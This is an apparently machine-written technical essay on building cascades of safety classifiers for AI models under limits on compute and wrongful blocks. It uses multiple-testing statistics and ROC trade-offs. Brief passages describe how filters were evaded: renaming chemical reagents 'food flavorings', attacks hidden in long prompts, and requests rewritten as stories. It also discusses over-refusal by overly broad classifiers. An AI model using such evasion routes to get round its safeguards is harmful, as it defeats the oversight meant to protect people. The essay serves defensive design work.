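# Designing pipelines of many safety policy classifiers under limits on compute and delay

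## What the pipeline must do and how its errors and costs are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI model for one kind of forbidden content, such as fraud, exposed private data, instructions for weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Companies that offer a large model to the public often run a dozen or more of them. A pipeline consists of these classifiers and the rules that determine which of them run on a given message and what happens after a positive result. All traffic passes through the pipeline, so it adds computation and delay to every message. The company also loses goodwill whenever the pipeline stops something harmless.

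The natural unit to classify is the exchange, meaning one user message and the model's response to it, because a response can look harmless when read without the message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got past a filter that checked only responses by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier flags an exchange when its result is positive, and the pipeline may then escalate the exchange to another classifier or block it.

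### Policies and the classifiers that enforce them

A safety policy is a document in ordinary language that lists the content a company forbids. Better policies also list related content that the company allows. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 such documents from online platforms, employers, regulators and professional bodies, and sorted their contents into over 400 risk categories containing more than 1,000 specific rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on rules that forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but expressly allow explanations of high-school chemistry. They call the list of permitted content essential for limiting needless refusals.

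There are good reasons to keep a separate classifier for each policy, or at least a separate label in the output of a shared one, rather than combine all the policies in one document and train a single classifier to answer "allowed" or "forbidden". One is that performance varies widely across subjects. When Kang and colleagues ran 19 guard models on their rules, WildGuard caught 90% of the violations of rules drawn from European data-protection law and 50% of the violations concerning unsafe code, a difference that a pooled figure would not show.

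Different harms also call for different responses. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can run several classifiers at once, each for its own kind of harm. When a classifier flags possible spam or malware, the system may only add instructions to the model's prompt, while in a narrow set of cases it stops the response altogether. Engineers can also fix one classifier without changing the rest. For example, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier so broad that it diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. The company rewrote that classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut the diversions by about 85% in its own tests.

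Some classifiers use almost no compute, while others use nearly as much as the model they guard. Keyword rules, which match words or patterns, use the least, but they miss harmful ideas stated in inoffensive words. For example, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, includes a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The statement contains no slur for a rule to match, and even OLMo-2-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, failed to flag it.

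Small encoders come next. They are compact language models that turn a text into scores without generating text. In the traditional method described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns from the labels to separate content that violates the policy from content that doesn't. The classifier isn't given the policy text, so it must be retrained when the policy changes.

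A probe is smaller still, and it also saves compute by reusing the deployed model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model has already computed in order to answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate model of four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. But probes are not necessarily robust. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe which averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, while a better-designed probe missed 3%.

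The next step up is a fine-tuned language model, which has had extra training for the classification task. Sharma and colleagues made theirs from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most flexible kind is a reasoning model that reads the policy text with the exchange and writes out its reasoning before the verdict, so changing the policy only requires editing the text. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them, and that they are slow and expensive to run on all content. Newer papers try to reduce the reasoning required. *LPG* (2026) compresses the written reasoning into a few internal steps, and *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a model with four billion parameters to choose when to reason. On policies held out of its training, AdaGuard scored 88.2, against 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters.

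### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers produce a score, a number that rises with the likelihood of a violation. The deployer picks a threshold and the classifier flags every exchange that scores above it. Writing $s_k(x)$ for the score of exchange $x$ under policy $k$, and $t_k$ for the threshold, the classifier flags $x$ when $s_k(x) > t_k$. Lowering $t_k$ catches more violations and more harmless exchanges with them. (A language model that simply answers yes or no has no such dial.)

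The miss rate is the share of violating exchanges that get through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that one classifier flags. Prevalence is the share of all exchanges that violate a given policy, and it depends on the traffic, not the classifier.

A classifier's false alarm rate and miss rate depend heavily on what people send, so a quoted false alarm rate means little without knowing the traffic it was measured on. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as a classifier for requests to help with cyberattacks. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain how a well-known data breach happened. It missed 9% of plainly worded attack requests and 21% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

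### The example service

The arithmetic here uses an invented service that handles a million exchanges a day under twelve policies. For each policy, the company has two classifiers, one of which uses more compute than the other. The unit of compute is one run of the more compute-intensive classifier on one exchange.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Exchanges a day | 1,000,000 |
| Prevalence of each policy's violations | 1 in 5,000, or 200 a day |
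| Violating exchanges a day, all twelve policies | 2,400 (none violates two policies) |
| Harmless exchanges a day | 997,600 |
| Expensive classifier | costs 1 unit, catches 95%, false alarm rate 0.1% |
| Cheap classifier | costs 0.1 unit, catches 98%, false alarm rate 5% |
| Ceiling on compute | 1 unit per exchange on average |
| Ceiling on wrongful blocks | 0.3% of harmless exchanges, about 2,993 a day |

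The classifier that uses less compute catches three percentage points more because its threshold is low, but it also raises fifty times as many false alarms. The other classifier's figures are close to some real ones. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

The table below shows one day of results from the expensive classifier for a single policy. It leaves out the 2,200 exchanges that violate one of the other eleven policies.

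| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 998 | 996,602 | 997,600 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The false alarm rate is 998 out of 997,600, or 0.1%.

### Why most flags are wrong

Only 190 of the 1,188 flagged exchanges are violations, so about five flags in six are wrong even though both rates look excellent. Harmless exchanges outnumber violations of the policy by 5,000 to one, so flagging even a tiny fraction of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

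The share of flags that are right goes by the name of precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the formula for a chosen prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \, Se}{\pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}$$

Here $Se$, the sensitivity, is one minus the miss rate, and $Sp$, the specificity, is one minus the false alarm rate. With $\pi = 0.0002$, $Se = 0.95$ and $Sp = 0.999$, the precision is 16%. The same classifier would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set with as many violations as harmless exchanges. On live traffic, only about one in 255 flags from the low-compute classifier is correct.

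The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would improve precision more than catching more violations. If the compute-intensive classifier caught every violation, its precision would rise only to 17%. Halving its false alarm rate would raise precision to 28%. For half its flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.019%, or one harmless exchange in 5,300.

A classifier's test results can hide how often it will raise false alarms in real use. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries and tested it on a few hundred synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations are rare in real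 traffic. The test was also too small to distinguish a false alarm rate of zero from one of 0.1%, which would produce less than one false alarm on average in a few hundred harmless prompts. On live traffic, the classifier raised false alarms, some of them on conversations about news from the Middle East.

When violations are rare, false alarms distort measurement as well as enforcement. Estimating prevalence by counting the compute-intensive classifier's flags would give nearly six times the true figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for a rare policy, the relative error is roughly the false alarm rate divided by the prevalence, and missed violations contribute little by comparison. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in method can substantially change the reported numbers for conversations that suggest psychosis,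 mania or suicidal thinking.

Expert reviewers in the prevalence study found that most false positives were close to the policy line and few were plainly innocent. Wrongly blocking a borderline exchange is still an error, but it probably loses less goodwill than refusing a request for a cake recipe.

### What real deployers have spent

The first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained by Sharma and colleagues, are the best-documented case. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Writing a year later, Cunningham and colleagues give the first figure as 23% and call the second a refusal rate of 0.38%, though it is an increase over the unguarded model's rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where 0.38%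 comes to 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues still say that the added cost and refusals limited how practical the system was to deploy.

Those filters covered only chemical weapons, so a single policy may have used more than the example service allows for all twelve.

The successor uses far less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop. The size of that drop depends on the baseline, because the older type of system refused only 0.073% of production traffic in the paper's own side-by-side comparison.

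OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Anthropic's 23.7% is compute added on top of the rest, which works out to about 19% of the total, so the two companies' upper figures are not far apart.

As a rough guide to what a "unit" might mean, Anthropic has estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. At that price, a budget of one expensive run per exchange is generous, and twelve runs would cost three times as much as running the model they protect.

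Users notice wrongful blocks per session rather than per exchange. If errors were independent, a wrongful-block rate of 0.3% per exchange would interrupt about 6% of harmless twenty-exchange sessions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's deliberately cautious safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, correct triggers included. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

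### The design problem as a formula

The pipeline should let through as little harm as possible within its limits. For policy $k$, let $w_k$ be the harm weight, meaning how bad one missed violation is compared with a missed violation of another policy. Let $\pi_k$ be the prevalence and $m_k$ the miss rate of the whole pipeline for that policy, after every stage has run. The problem is then

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k \, \pi_k \, m_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \le C_{\max}, \quad D \le D_{\max}, \quad B \le B_{\max}$$

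$C$ is the average compute per exchange, which is the sum of each classifier's compute per run times the share of traffic it runs on. Because $C$ is an average, the pipeline can use five units on one suspicious exchange if it uses very little on the rest. Cascades rely on this by running a low-compute classifier on everything and a high-compute one only on what the first passes on. $D$ is the delay a user experiences, either on average or, more strictly, for the slowest one exchange in a hundred. $B$ is the wrongful-block rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the pipeline blocks under any policy.

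The example service cannot meet its limits by running a classifier for every policy on every exchange. Running all twelve expensive classifiers would miss only 120 violations a day, but it would use 12 units of compute against a limit of 1 and could wrongly block up to 1.2% of harmless exchanges against a limit of 0.3%. Running twelve cheap classifiers would use 1.2 units, which is still too much, and blocking on their flags alone would stop at least 5% of harmless exchanges. The compute limit allows only one expensive classifier, covering one policy, which would catch 190 violations a day and miss the other 2,210.

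Some teams weight false alarms against other errors instead of setting a ceiling on them. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses and 2 on false alarms over harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates and violations are rare, a single miss can outweigh many false alarms in ordinary traffic, despite the ten-to-one weighting. At a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, one missed violation counts as much as about 500 wrongful blocks of ordinary exchanges.

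A more serious objection is that the sum does not reflect how misses are spread across policies. Consider two pipelines for the example service, with equal harm weights. One misses 20% of violations under every policy, or 480 a day. The other misses 5% under eleven policies and all violations under the twelfth, or 310 a day. The second has the lower sum, even though it catches no violations of the twelfth policy. People who want what that policy forbids would presumably find out, and the prevalence of violations would soon rise above 1 in 5,000.

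The alternative is to cap each policy's miss rate separately, say at 25%, which rules out the second pipeline. Statisticians have studied this approach as Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps some kinds of error below fixed limits and minimises the others. Tian and Feng's *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) extended it from two classes to many. Zhang, Tian and Li's *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) uses a version that minimises a weighted sum of the error rates of all classes while keeping the error rate of each class in a chosen set $S$ below its own limit $\alpha_k$. This is close to the problem a safety pipeline must solve, but it counts labelling a fraud request as a weapons request as an error, which makes no difference to a pipeline that blocks both. It also has no term for compute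 or delay.

Separate ceilings may be impossible to satisfy together, as Zhang and colleagues point out for the general problem. In the example service, using only compute-intensive classifiers to keep every policy's miss rate within 5% would take twelve times the available compute. Minimising the sum always gives an answer, though possibly a poor one, provided the pipeline can meet the other limits.

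The set $S$ need not contain every policy. A sensible compromise is to put a ceiling on the error rate for the two or three policies where a gap would be intolerable and let the weighted sum distribute the remaining effort. Tian and Feng's method connects the two approaches by increasing the weight of each class that has a ceiling until its error rate comes under the limit. The method also checks for limits that no classifier could meet.

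## Dividing the allowance for wrongful blocks among policies

The example service may wrongly block at most 0.3% of harmless exchanges, whether it enforces one policy or twelve. Every classifier that can block an exchange uses up part of this allowance. Suppose the service had no compute limit, ran all twelve compute-intensive classifiers on every exchange, and blocked whenever at least one flagged it. This is the any-positive rule, known in medicine as parallel testing.

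### Why false alarms add up and detections don't

Only the weapons classifier has a real chance of flagging a weapons request, but any of the twelve classifiers could mistakenly flag a request for help with a cover letter.

The other eleven can still catch a weapons request by accident. If each of them flags it 0.1% of the time, like any other exchange outside its subject, at least one of the eleven will do so about 1.1% of the time. That only matters for the 5% of violations that the right classifier misses, so detection rises from 95% to 95.05%. Over all 2,400 violations, the accidents catch about one more a day. (Several classifiers for the same policy would behave very differently, because each would have a real chance at the same violations.)

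False alarms follow a product rule. Let $a_k$ be the false alarm rate of the classifier for policy $k$, which therefore leaves a harmless exchange alone with probability $1-a_k$. If the classifiers err independently, the chance that all twelve leave it alone is the product of these probabilities, and the wrongful-block rate is what remains:

$$B = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{12} (1 - a_k)$$

With every $a_k$ at 0.1%, $B = 1 - 0.999^{12}$, or 1.19%. The service would then block about 11,900 harmless exchanges a day, four times the allowance. Better classifiers would lower $B$, but perhaps not enough. Cunningham and colleagues reached a refusal rate of 0.05% for a single area, weapons of mass destruction. If each of the twelve policies had that rate, together they would refuse about 0.6% of traffic, and most of those refusals would be mistakes because violations are so rare in the example service.

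Real classifiers do not err independently. A harmless question about a ransomware attack on a hospital might set off the classifiers for cyberattacks, fraud and privacy together, and the service can only block it once. Overlap of this kind lowers the wrongful-block rate. Whatever the pattern of overlap, the rate stays between two bounds:

$$\max_k a_k \;\le\; B \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{12} a_k$$

The lower bound, 0.1% or 998 exchanges a day, applies if all twelve classifiers err on exactly the same exchanges. The upper bound, 1.2% or 11,971 a day, applies if no two err on the same exchange. If the classifiers err independently, the total is close to the upper bound, because rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

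The classifiers' false flags would have to overlap very heavily to keep the service within its limit. The twelve classifiers raise 11,971 false flags a day and the service may wrongly block 2,993 exchanges, so each wrongly blocked exchange would need to have four false flags on average. If all the false flags fall within the 1% of harmless traffic that touches on sensitive subjects, and each classifier flags a tenth of that traffic at random, the wrongful-block rate is 0.72%, still more than twice the limit. A company should measure the overlap on its own traffic, but it probably can't rely on overlap alone to meet the limit.

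### Treating each policy as a hypothesis

Statisticians faced this problem before content filters existed. A researcher who compares two drugs on fifteen outcomes will often find a difference on one of them by chance. The standard approach starts with a null hypothesis for each comparison. Here, the null hypothesis for policy $k$ is "this exchange does not violate policy $k$", and flagging the exchange under policy $k$ means rejecting that hypothesis.

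The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, requires this probability to stay below a chosen level $\alpha$ no matter which hypotheses are true. On a harmless exchange, all twelve hypotheses are true, so the family-wise error rate is the wrongful-block rate and $\alpha$ is 0.3%.

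Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often need a less strict criterion than the family-wise error rate. If $R$ is the number of rejected hypotheses and $V$ the number rejected wrongly, the false discovery rate is the expected value of $V/R$, with $V/R$ set to zero when $R = 0$. A researcher with forty findings may accept two wrong ones, but under the family-wise criterion that result is a failure.

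The two rates are equal on a harmless exchange. Every flag there is wrong, so $V/R$ is 1 if any classifier flags the exchange and 0 if none does, and its expected value is the probability of at least one flag. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that the rates are equal whenever every null hypothesis is true. Adopting the false discovery rate would therefore not loosen a company's limit on blocking harmless exchanges.

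These methods work on p-values, and classifiers produce scores. Holm's "obtained level" supplies the conversion: it is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as high as the one observed. For a classifier, the company can estimate it from a sample of $n$ harmless exchanges $h_1, \dots, h_n$:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_k(h_i) \ge s_k(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 24 of 100,000 harmless exchanges score $x$ or higher on classifier $k$, the p-value $p_k(x)$ is about 0.025%. Converting scores to p-values puts twelve classifiers with incompatible scales on a common scale. Flagging every exchange whose p-value on a given classifier is at most 0.025% gives that classifier a false alarm rate of about 0.025%.

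The limit on wrongful blocks holds only on average over the traffic, because the p-values above describe a harmless exchange drawn at random. People who ask many innocent security questions will be wrongly blocked more often. Holm's definition is stricter: it takes the highest probability over all situations in which the hypothesis is true. Here that would mean the harmless exchanges that look most like violations, and no useful threshold could meet that standard.

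Live traffic also contains some violations. In a sample of 100,000 unlabelled exchanges, about 20 violate any given policy, and most of them score near the top, where the threshold has to go. Unless someone removes them from the sample, the company will set its threshold too high and miss violations it could have caught.

### Four procedures that block nearly the same exchanges

The Bonferroni method divides $\alpha$ equally and flags under policy $k$ when $p_k \le \alpha/12$, or 0.025%. It relies on Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. This gives the upper bound above, so the method keeps the wrongful-block rate at or below 0.3% regardless of the overlap.

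If the classifiers err independently, Bonferroni is slightly too strict. Solving the product rule for equal shares gives a threshold of

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/12} = 0.02503\%$$

This is the Šidák correction, which permits four more wrongful blocks a day than Bonferroni for the example service. *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Šidák, 1967) showed that for normally distributed quantities with any correlations, the chance that all of them stay within symmetric limits is at least the product of the separate chances, so assuming independence is the cautious choice. A classifier's threshold limits the score on one side only, and for that case Šidák cites a theorem by David Slepian that gives the same guarantee if no two scores are negatively correlated. A single model that divides a fixed total of probability among twelve labels could break that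 condition, since raising one label's score lowers the others, but this hardly matters when the two corrections differ by only four wrongful blocks a day.

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $\alpha/12$, the next with $\alpha/11$, then $\alpha/10$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It can detect considerably more effects than Bonferroni. In Holm's example of ten tests, four have no effect, four have large effects and two have moderate ones. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 57% of the time. Holm concluded that people should use his procedure wherever they use Bonferroni.

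Replacing Bonferroni's method with Holm's does not change which exchanges the service blocks. The service blocks an exchange if it has at least one flag, and both methods raise at least one flag exactly when the smallest p-value is at most $\alpha/12$. The methods differ only in how many further flags they attach to a blocked exchange. If an exchange has a p-value of 0.020% for fraud and 0.026% for privacy, Bonferroni flags only fraud. Holm flags both, because it compares the second-smallest p-value with $\alpha/11$, which is 0.027%. The extra flags could matter for the records or for deciding which team looks at the account.

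The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also sorts the p-values, but it finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $iq/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the target false discovery rate. It then rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg applied it to 15 outcomes from a trial of heart-attack treatments. The p-value for the difference in deaths was the fourth-smallest, at 0.0095, which was above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 but below the new procedure's limit of 0.0133 for that rank.

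This procedure can block exchanges that Bonferroni lets through. With $q$ at 0.3%, two p-values of 0.04% are enough, since the second-smallest need only be under 0.05%. But each violation in the example service breaks only one policy, so exchanges with two middling scores will mostly be harmless questions on a sensitive subject. Classifiers tend to err together on these exchanges, whereas the proof that the procedure keeps to its target assumes independent tests. A service that needs only to decide whether to block can reasonably use Bonferroni and focus on the size of each policy's share.

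### What the limit costs in detection

Cutting each classifier's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.025% means raising its threshold, which lets more violations through. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) shows how many: it plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The example service has only one known point on that curve, 95% at 0.1%, so the rest needs an assumption. A common one is that the scores of harmless and violating exchanges each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

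$$Se(a) = \Phi(d - z_a)$$

Here $z_a$ is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $a$, and $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that the variable falls below $y$. At $a = 0.1\%$, $z_a$ is 3.09, and a detection rate of 95% requires $d - z_a$ to be 1.645, so $d$ is 4.735. With the same $d$, lowering $a$ to 0.025% raises $z_a$ to 3.48 and reduces the detection rate to $\Phi(1.254)$, or about 89.5%.

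The service would miss about 252 violations a day rather than 120, and wrongly block about 2,990 harmless exchanges rather than 11,900. That is 68 fewer wrongful blocks for each additional miss. The same curve shows the effect of using the contaminated sample described earlier: if the company set its threshold so that 0.025% of unlabelled traffic scored above it, detection would drop to about 83%.

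Published error rates from Kramár and colleagues allow a check on the curve's shape, because they cover two different weightings of misses and false alarms. For the probe design they selected, changing the weighting cut false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.21% and raised misses on plainly worded attacks from 8.6% to 16.7%. A two-normal curve fitted to the first pair of rates predicts 16.8% misses at the lower false-alarm rate. The curve is much less accurate for a design found by automated program search, where it predicts about 14% misses and the paper reports 24%. So 89.5% is a plausible figure for the example service, but a real service should measure its own curve.

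The selected probe also missed more of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, 70% after the change compared with 42% before. A stricter threshold misses violations that score close to harmless text, and people who disguise their requests are often the ones a company most wants to stop.

### Giving severe policies a larger share

Nothing in Boole's inequality requires equal shares. Any set of false alarm rates that adds up to 0.3% keeps the wrongful-block rate within the limit, so the company can choose the set that lets through the least harm. In the notation of the design problem, it wants to

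$$\text{minimise } \sum_k w_k \pi_k \left(1 - Se_k(a_k)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k a_k = 0.3\%$$

Imagine moving a sliver of the allowance from policy $j$ to policy $k$. The harm prevented under $k$ grows by $w_k \pi_k$ times the slope of its ROC curve, and the harm prevented under $j$ shrinks by the corresponding amount. If the two amounts differ, moving the sliver in one direction or the other reduces total harm. At the best division, then, no such move helps, and

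$$w_k \, \pi_k \, Se_k'(a_k) = \lambda \quad \text{for every policy } k$$

where $\lambda$ is the same number for all of them. A little more false alarm rate must prevent the same amount of weighted harm wherever the company spends it.

For the two-normal curve, the slope is $\exp(d z_a - d^2/2)$, which is about 195 at a false alarm rate of 0.025% and 31 at 0.1%. Allowing ten more wrongful blocks a day under one policy would catch about 0.4 more violations a day at the 0.025% rate, but only 0.06 more at 0.1%. Because returns diminish so steeply, an equal split is best when the policies are alike.

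Suppose two of the twelve policies concern severe harms, such as weapons and child safety. The company could let those two keep their allowances of 0.1% each and have the other ten share the remaining 0.1%, at 0.01% each. Detection would stay at 95% for the two severe-harm policies and fall to about 84.5% for the other ten. The table compares this division with an equal split and with the division that exactly satisfies the equation if a severe violation counts ten times as much as any other.

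| Division of the 0.3% | False alarm rate, severe / other | Detection, severe / other | Missed a day | Missed a day, severe counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.025% / 0.025% | 89.5% / 89.5% | 252 | 629 |
| Two keep 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.01% | 95% / 84.5% | 330 | 510 |
| Best for tenfold weight | 0.081% / 0.014% | 94.3% / 86.4% | 295 | 499 |

Letting two policies keep 0.1% is clearly better than the other division if severe violations weigh ten times as much as others, but worse by 78 violations a day if all weigh the same. The two divisions are equally good when a severe violation weighs about 4.6 times as much as another. The company doesn't need to know its weights precisely, because this rough split comes within about 2% of the best one at a tenfold weight and would be the best one at about twentyfold.

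The equation multiplies each policy's harm weight by the prevalence of its violations, so a severe policy with ten times the weight but a tenth of the violations gets no more than an ordinary share of the allowance. If the company wants a high detection rate for a very rare violation, it must give that policy a very large weight or set a separate ceiling on its miss rate.

The best division also depends on the quality of each classifier. Suppose one policy's classifier separated violations from harmless exchanges by six standard deviations instead of 4.735. It would catch 99.4% of violations at a false alarm rate of 0.025%, and the slope there would be 18 rather than 195. Most of an excellent classifier's share should therefore go to the others.

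Uneven shares also determine which users are wrongly blocked. With two policies at 0.1% each, those two cause about two-thirds of all wrongful blocks, mainly of people with legitimate reasons to discuss the subjects they cover. The formula weights every wrongful block equally, so it doesn't account for this.

### What Gemini's error weights would imply for twelve policies

Published harm weights are hard to find, but the error weights that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini show how one team traded off errors within a single policy, on cyberattacks. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. They wanted a classifier that almost never fires on ordinary prompts, and they accepted that it would sometimes fire on security questions. They chose thresholds using only ordinary prompts and plain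 attacks, so the ratio of 50 to 5 set the thresholds, and the weight of 2 affected only the comparison of finished classifiers.

Minimising $50a + 5(1 - Se(a))$ means lowering the threshold until the slope of the ROC curve has fallen to 10. On the example service's curve, that happens at a false alarm rate of about 0.22%, with 97% detection. This may be a sensible choice for a single policy, but twelve policies with the same weights would block about 2.6% of harmless exchanges, more than eight times the allowance. To bring each policy's false alarm rate down to 0.025%, the weight on ordinary false alarms would have to be about 195 times the weight on misses instead of ten times. Twelve teams could each tune a classifier with reasonable weights and still exceed the allowance together, because none of them is responsible for the total.

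The researchers had earlier used a weight of 1 on misses, but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. They also tried a fixed cutoff on the false alarm rate, but dropped it because the measure jumped when a classifier crossed the cutoff, which they found too confusing. A company can use both methods by setting a firm limit on total wrongful blocks and using weights to divide that allowance among policies.

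The weight of 2 protects security professionals more than its size suggests, because it applies to the rate of wrongful blocks within a small group. If harmless security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, wrongly blocking one counts about four times as much as wrongly blocking an ordinary exchange. At about 4%, the two would count the same.

### When the share of wrong flags is the better target

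Some flags lead to a human reviewer instead of a block. A reviewer who opens a harmless exchange loses a few minutes, and the user notices nothing, though some users would object to anyone reading it. The main concern is whether enough of the flagged exchanges are real violations to justify the reviewers' time, and the false discovery rate directly measures the share that are not. One of Benjamini and Hochberg's examples is similar. When chemicals are screened as possible drugs, too many false leads would burden the second phase of testing.

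Here the family of tests is one policy applied to the day's million exchanges, whereas for blocking it was twelve policies applied to one exchange. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the highest false alarm rate $a$ at which $a$ times the number of tests, divided by the number of flags, stays within the target share of false alarms among flags. With a target of 50%, the example service would use a false alarm rate of about 0.018% per policy. Reviewers for that policy would receive about 350 exchanges a day, half of them violations. At the original 0.1%, they would receive 1,188, of which 190 were violations. The lower rate therefore misses about 15 more violations a day but saves reviewers from reading more than 800 harmless exchanges.

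With a target of this kind, the threshold changes with the traffic. If violations of the policy rose tenfold, the procedure would loosen the threshold, and the number of harmless exchanges in the queue would rise from about 175 to 1,900 a day. That is acceptable for a review queue, because half the items would still be violations, provided the company can find enough reviewers. With automatic blocking, more harmless exchanges would be blocked whenever attackers were busy, which is a good reason to keep a fixed limit there.

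### Repeated looks at the same conversation

The calculations so far use one score per classifier for each exchange. But many classifiers score each token as the model writes it, and stop the response as soon as one score passes the threshold. A response of 1,000 tokens then has 1,000 chances of a false alarm. If errors were independent across tokens, keeping the false alarm rate for the whole response at 0.025% would require a rate of one in four million per token. Neighbouring tokens get similar scores, so the actual requirement is less strict, but length still has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens. It flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

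Score smoothing reduces the problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens before comparing the average with the threshold. A single token with an unusually high score then has little effect, while a passage that scores high throughout still exceeds the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens when they train their probe. In use, they switch to a moving average that blends each new score into the previous average, so the system stores only one number. They found that smoothing lowered the share of successful attacks when thresholds were set for the same refusal rate.

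Smoothing can also make a probe miss more attacks. For another probe design, Kramár and colleagues compared scoring by the highest-scoring tokens with scoring by the highest average over any ten-token window. The windows cut false alarms on very long prompts from 6.5% to 1.0% but raised misses on very long attacks from zero to 5.2%. Averaging over the whole prompt smooths too much, because the other tokens dilute the signal from a short harmful request. Too little smoothing leaves too many false alarms. A linear probe whose moving average gave half the weight to the latest token flagged 14% of the harmless long prompts.

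However it smooths the scores, the company should calculate p-values from the highest score in each complete exchange. The p-values then account for scoring each exchange many times, as long as exchanges in the harmless sample are about as long as those in live traffic.

The same multiplication continues from one exchange to the next. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, use the product rule for medical tests that people take many times. In the notation used here, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of $T$ harmless exchanges is

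$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{12} (1 - a_k)^{T}$$

With every $a_k$ at 0.025% and $T$ at 20, this gives the earlier figure of about 6%. Holding the whole session to 0.3% would mean dividing the allowance among 240 looks, which would lower detection to about 70% on the two-normal curve. The company should therefore decide whether the 0.3% limit applies to each exchange or to the whole session before dividing it among policies.

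White and Algeri applied their formula to American screening guidelines for eleven diseases. They estimate that 85.5% of women and 38.9% of men in their baseline groups would have at least one false positive in a lifetime. Adding routine prostate tests, each wrong for about 10% of healthy men, raises the men's figure to 74.2%. Similarly, adding one classifier with a high false positive rate can greatly increase a pipeline's overall rate of wrongful blocks.

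Those figures assume independence, but a large trial measured how false positives accumulate over repeated tests. Croswell, Kramer and colleagues (2009), in *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening*, followed 68,436 people who were offered four kinds of test over three years. After 14 tests, the risk of at least one false positive was 60.4% for men and 48.8% for women. Much of that risk came on the first day. In the test-by-test figures published with the paper, the men's risk was 20.3% after three tests and 36.7% after the fourth, usually an examination of the lower bowel with a flexible scope.

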